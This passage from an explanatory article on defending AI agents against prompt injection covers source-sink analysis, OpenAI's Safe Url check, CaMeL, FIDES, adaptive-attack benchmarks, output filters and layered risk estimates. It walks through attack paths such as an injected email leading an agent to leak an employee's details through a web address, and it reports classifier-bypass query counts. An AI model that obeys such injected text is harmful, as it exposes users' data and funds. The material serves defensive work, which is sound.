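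## What limits the damage when an attack succeeds?

Ordinary software can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do, whatever text its model has read. The strictest designs prevent injected text from determining which actions the agent takes. Agents built this way complete fewer tasks, and attackers can still misuse the actions that remain available.

### From source to sink

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to get them, for example by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived. The employer expects this, so its software limits how much the employee can refund, and the limit works even when the employee believes the lie. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would be subject to, and to apply the same ones to the agent.

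OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to find where an agent needs limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by blocking the path between them.

In the case of the restructuring email, the path has three steps:

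1. The agent reads the attacker's email, which is the source, because the user has asked for research on the day's messages.
2. It finds the genuine HR message and copies the employee's name and address.
3. It puts these details into a web address on the attacker's server and tries to open it. This request is the sink, because it carries the data out.

A safeguard called Safe Url checks the request before it leaves. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a crawler, similar to a search engine's, builds an index of public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. The agent may automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index, because such an address is unlikely to contain the user's private data. An address containing the employee's details would not match, so the software would either tell the agent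 to try something else or show the user a warning and let them decide.

This check does not have to recognise the attack. Encoding the stolen data, as in Radware's attack, would not get past it, because the encoded address would still be missing from the index.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites too weak, because many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people might learn to click through them.

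Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the Safe Url check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Its author, a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, points out that an agent's choice among indexed pages can still reveal small amounts of information. He also warns that developers may forget to add the check to some products, since an earlier version was missing from OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps. Safe Url also covers only web requests, so it would not stop an agent from emailing a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

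### The NCSC's advice on privileges

David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and to judge its impact by the worst the attacker could do with them. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails a company can't open its personnel files, so an LLM that reads the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

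Cline's issue-sorting agent broke this rule. Under it, an agent that read issue titles from strangers would not have been able to execute commands.

David C also recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

The rule is harder to apply to a personal assistant. A user may want it to read a stranger's email and then add a meeting to the user's calendar, which the stranger has no right to change. CaMeL and FIDES deal with this by tracking individual pieces of data, so one untrusted email doesn't have to restrict everything the agent does.

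### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which uses two models and an interpreter (a program that runs code one step at a time). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

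1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
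4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is ordinary code that checks the tool, the values it will use and their tags, then allows or denies the action, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the software can ask for approval.

An injection in the email might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, on which CaMeL builds, could not prevent this, but CaMeL's policy can block the use of that address because its tag shows that it came from an untrusted source. The injection also can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. CaMeL is the nearest equivalent to the parameterised queries that protect databases, although the owner has to write correct policies and keep them up to date.

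CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by their assumptions succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The developers found two ways for private data to leak indirectly, one through errors that an attacker can trigger. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was much slower than filters and prompt-based defences, partly because the privileged model sometimes had to rewrite a program that failed.

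Another limitation is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. For example, CaMeL can't plan the tasks on a to-do list, because it would have to read the list first. An agent like Deep Research, which chooses its next source after reading the last one, would be hard to build this way.

### How FIDES labels information

FIDES, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent decide when to look at untrusted data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels that accompany each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything based on both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, a summary of both has fewer permitted readers:

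{Alice, Ben, Carol} ∩ {Ben, Carol, Dev} = {Ben, Carol}

The planning model's conversation also has labels. Once an untrusted email enters the conversation, the model's later decisions count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without reading its contents. The planning model can also open the variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted and restricts what the agent can do next.

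Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. One policy normally requires a trusted conversation for consequential actions, such as bank transfers. Another lets data go only to people who have permission to read it.

A user might ask the agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may tell the planning model only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also extracts the details, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing them. An attacker could cause a false event, but could not use a yes or no to give the planning model further instructions. Costa and colleagues did not use such restricted answers in their experiments, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them.

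If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES prevents the direct transfer of secret data to people who are not allowed to read it, but not indirect leaks. For example, someone who sees the agent create an event can infer that one of the emails contained a request. Blocking all such inferences would also block many useful tasks.

Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none with them. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes in the last case, but the researchers inspected these and concluded that the attacks had not really worked. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

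| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four areas, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss was intentional. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy blocked because the file was untrusted. Other tasks failed because the model had difficulty using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

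Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons unfair because benchmarks don't penalise agents without these defences for the human approvals they often need in real use before important actions. They developed Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the policies. It completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

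Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, all ten actions may go ahead.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems usually treat whatever the user enters as trusted, even if the user pasted in a stranger's text. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

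### Adaptive tests of these defences

Most of the published results for such defences come from static attacks. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but only against Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can relax them after reading a tool's results, so the researchers tried to convince this model that the harmful action was authorised and necessary.

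Static attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in only 2.6%, but the researchers suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. They used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks in each of three applications, and in one application no attack worked even without Progent. Under static attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind, and describe the results as preliminary.

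*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of ten defences, including CaMeL and Progent, on five main models. The attacker revised each injection six times and could see only how often it worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against the filter PIGuard rose from 0% for static attacks to 28.0% for adaptive ones. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but uses a language model to judge some instructions, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, a newer defence that some of the same researchers developed, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

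Six revisions are far fewer than the hundreds of queries in the studies by Nasr and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues. The results suggest that limits on actions are harder to defeat than filters, but a stronger attacker might still get around those limits.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, static attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. An injection in a to-do list can look like an ordinary item. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because they often limited the agent to read-only tools when the request was vague.

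### Checking the model's answers

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested a much simpler control, an output filter in the application's code that checked each answer before it reached the user and blocked it if it contained text from the system prompt. The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model sent ten prompts per round and learned from the replies.

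The five other defences that the researchers tested individually all failed within 277 rounds. A filter on incoming prompts lasted 39 rounds, and security rules in the system prompt lasted 49. The output filter, whether alone or combined with the others, allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (That is the paper's total, although it also mentions six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000.)

This result is weaker than it looks, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret or other system-prompt text word for word. A paraphrased or encoded secret could get past the filter without being counted. They acknowledge this weakness in both the filter and the scoring. They also did not test attacks that develop over several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

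Still, the filter's decision does not depend on how persuasive an attack is, and exact matching is enough to stop a model from repeating a known password. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is even safer. If a separate program logs in for the model, the model never sees the password and can't reveal it in any form.

### Permitted actions, false summaries and careless approval

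Permissions don't help much when the harmful action is one the agent is supposed to perform. The false supplier exploits an assistant's permission to pay invoices. CaMeL's tags would show that the new account number came from an email, but genuine suppliers also email their account numbers. The company could instead hold any payment to a new account until an employee has called the supplier on a phone number already on file, a control it might also use for a human bookkeeper.

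Attackers can also do damage while staying within a limit on each transaction. If software allows refunds of up to £50, a fraudster who gets 1,000 of them takes £50,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

CaMeL and FIDES don't guarantee accurate summaries. Costa and colleagues note that an injection could make the quarantined model return an empty summary even though the agent's actions remain correct. The invoice email that Barracuda described could also cause harm through a false summary alone. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded defending against such attacks from its goals.

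Human approval is a weak control if people stop reading the requests. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. If users read only one request in five, approval can stop at most a fifth of the attacks that reach them. Users might read requests more carefully if they received fewer, so the reduction in requests that Kolluri and colleagues achieved could improve security as well as save time.

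### A layered calculation

The effect of several layers depends on how well each one performs against the attacks that got past the layers before it:

breaches = attacks × share that pass the filter × share of those that the model obeys × share of the resulting actions that permissions allow

Suppose a company faces 10,000 attacks a month (the figures are invented). Its filter lets 1% of them through, or 100 attacks. The model obeys 2% of those and takes 2 harmful actions. Permissions stop 90% of these actions, so the company can expect an average of 0.2 breaches a month, or one every five months.

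The 2% might come from a test on ordinary attacks, but the attacks that pass a filter are the ones that look harmless, which may also make the model more likely to obey them. If the model obeys 30% of them, 30 harmful actions result, and the company can expect 3 breaches a month with the same filter and permissions.

Permissions can fail together with the other layers if attackers learn which actions are allowed. The last row of the table assumes that permissions stop only half of the harmful actions:

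| Assumption | Attacks past the filter | Harmful actions attempted | Breaches per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys 2%, permissions stop 90% | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Model obeys 30%, permissions stop 90% | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Model obeys 30%, permissions stop 50% | 100 | 30 | 15 |

Correlated failures can also make an improvement useless. Suppose the company buys a better filter that lets through 50 attacks instead of 100. If the model would have refused all 50 of the extra attacks the filter catches, 30 harmful actions still result, and the number of breaches stays at 3.

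To get a realistic estimate, testers should run the attacks that pass the filter on the main model, then check the resulting actions against the real permissions.

### Monitoring across many requests

A filter usually judges one request at a time, so it doesn't detect that the same person has already failed hundreds of times. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends also looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. AISI's automated attack needed about 660,000 queries to get past an Anthropic classifier and about 800,000 to get past an OpenAI one. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

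Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 flagged queries, and half of the attacker's queries are flagged. The attacker gets about 40 queries per account, so 660,000 queries would require 16,500 accounts. Closing accounts makes an attack much harder to develop, even though the classifier is no better at recognising a single attack.

Account bans are less useful against indirect injections, because the attacker may never contact the victim's AI provider. An attacker can develop a malicious email on their own computer, then send each victim a single copy. A provider can still look for similar text in many inboxes, or for many agents that suddenly try to contact the same unfamiliar server. This may not protect the earliest victims, but it can shorten the time that others are exposed. Attackers can make these patterns harder to find by varying the text and using several servers.

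### Deciding whether to accept the rest

An owner can start by estimating the yearly cost of breaches. At £2,000 each, 0.2 breaches a month cost £4,800 a year and 3 a month cost £72,000. If the agent saves the company £60,000 a year, it is worth using in the first case but not in the second.

The owner can then compare the cost of another control with the losses it would prevent. Suppose that phone checks on new payment details cost £15,000 a year and stop 80% of the 3 breaches a month. Annual losses fall from £72,000 to £14,400, which brings the total with the checks to £29,400, and the agent is worth using again. When failure rates are this uncertain, the owner should check that the decision still holds under the pessimistic estimate.

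A low expected loss is not enough if a single breach could ruin the company, as with an agent that can transfer £5 million. The owner could cap transfers, remove the tool or buy insurance, although insurance can't retrieve leaked medical records. If no combination of controls makes the worst case survivable, then by David C's advice the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

The owner also has to repeat the assessment when the agent gains new tools, such as access to a bank account.
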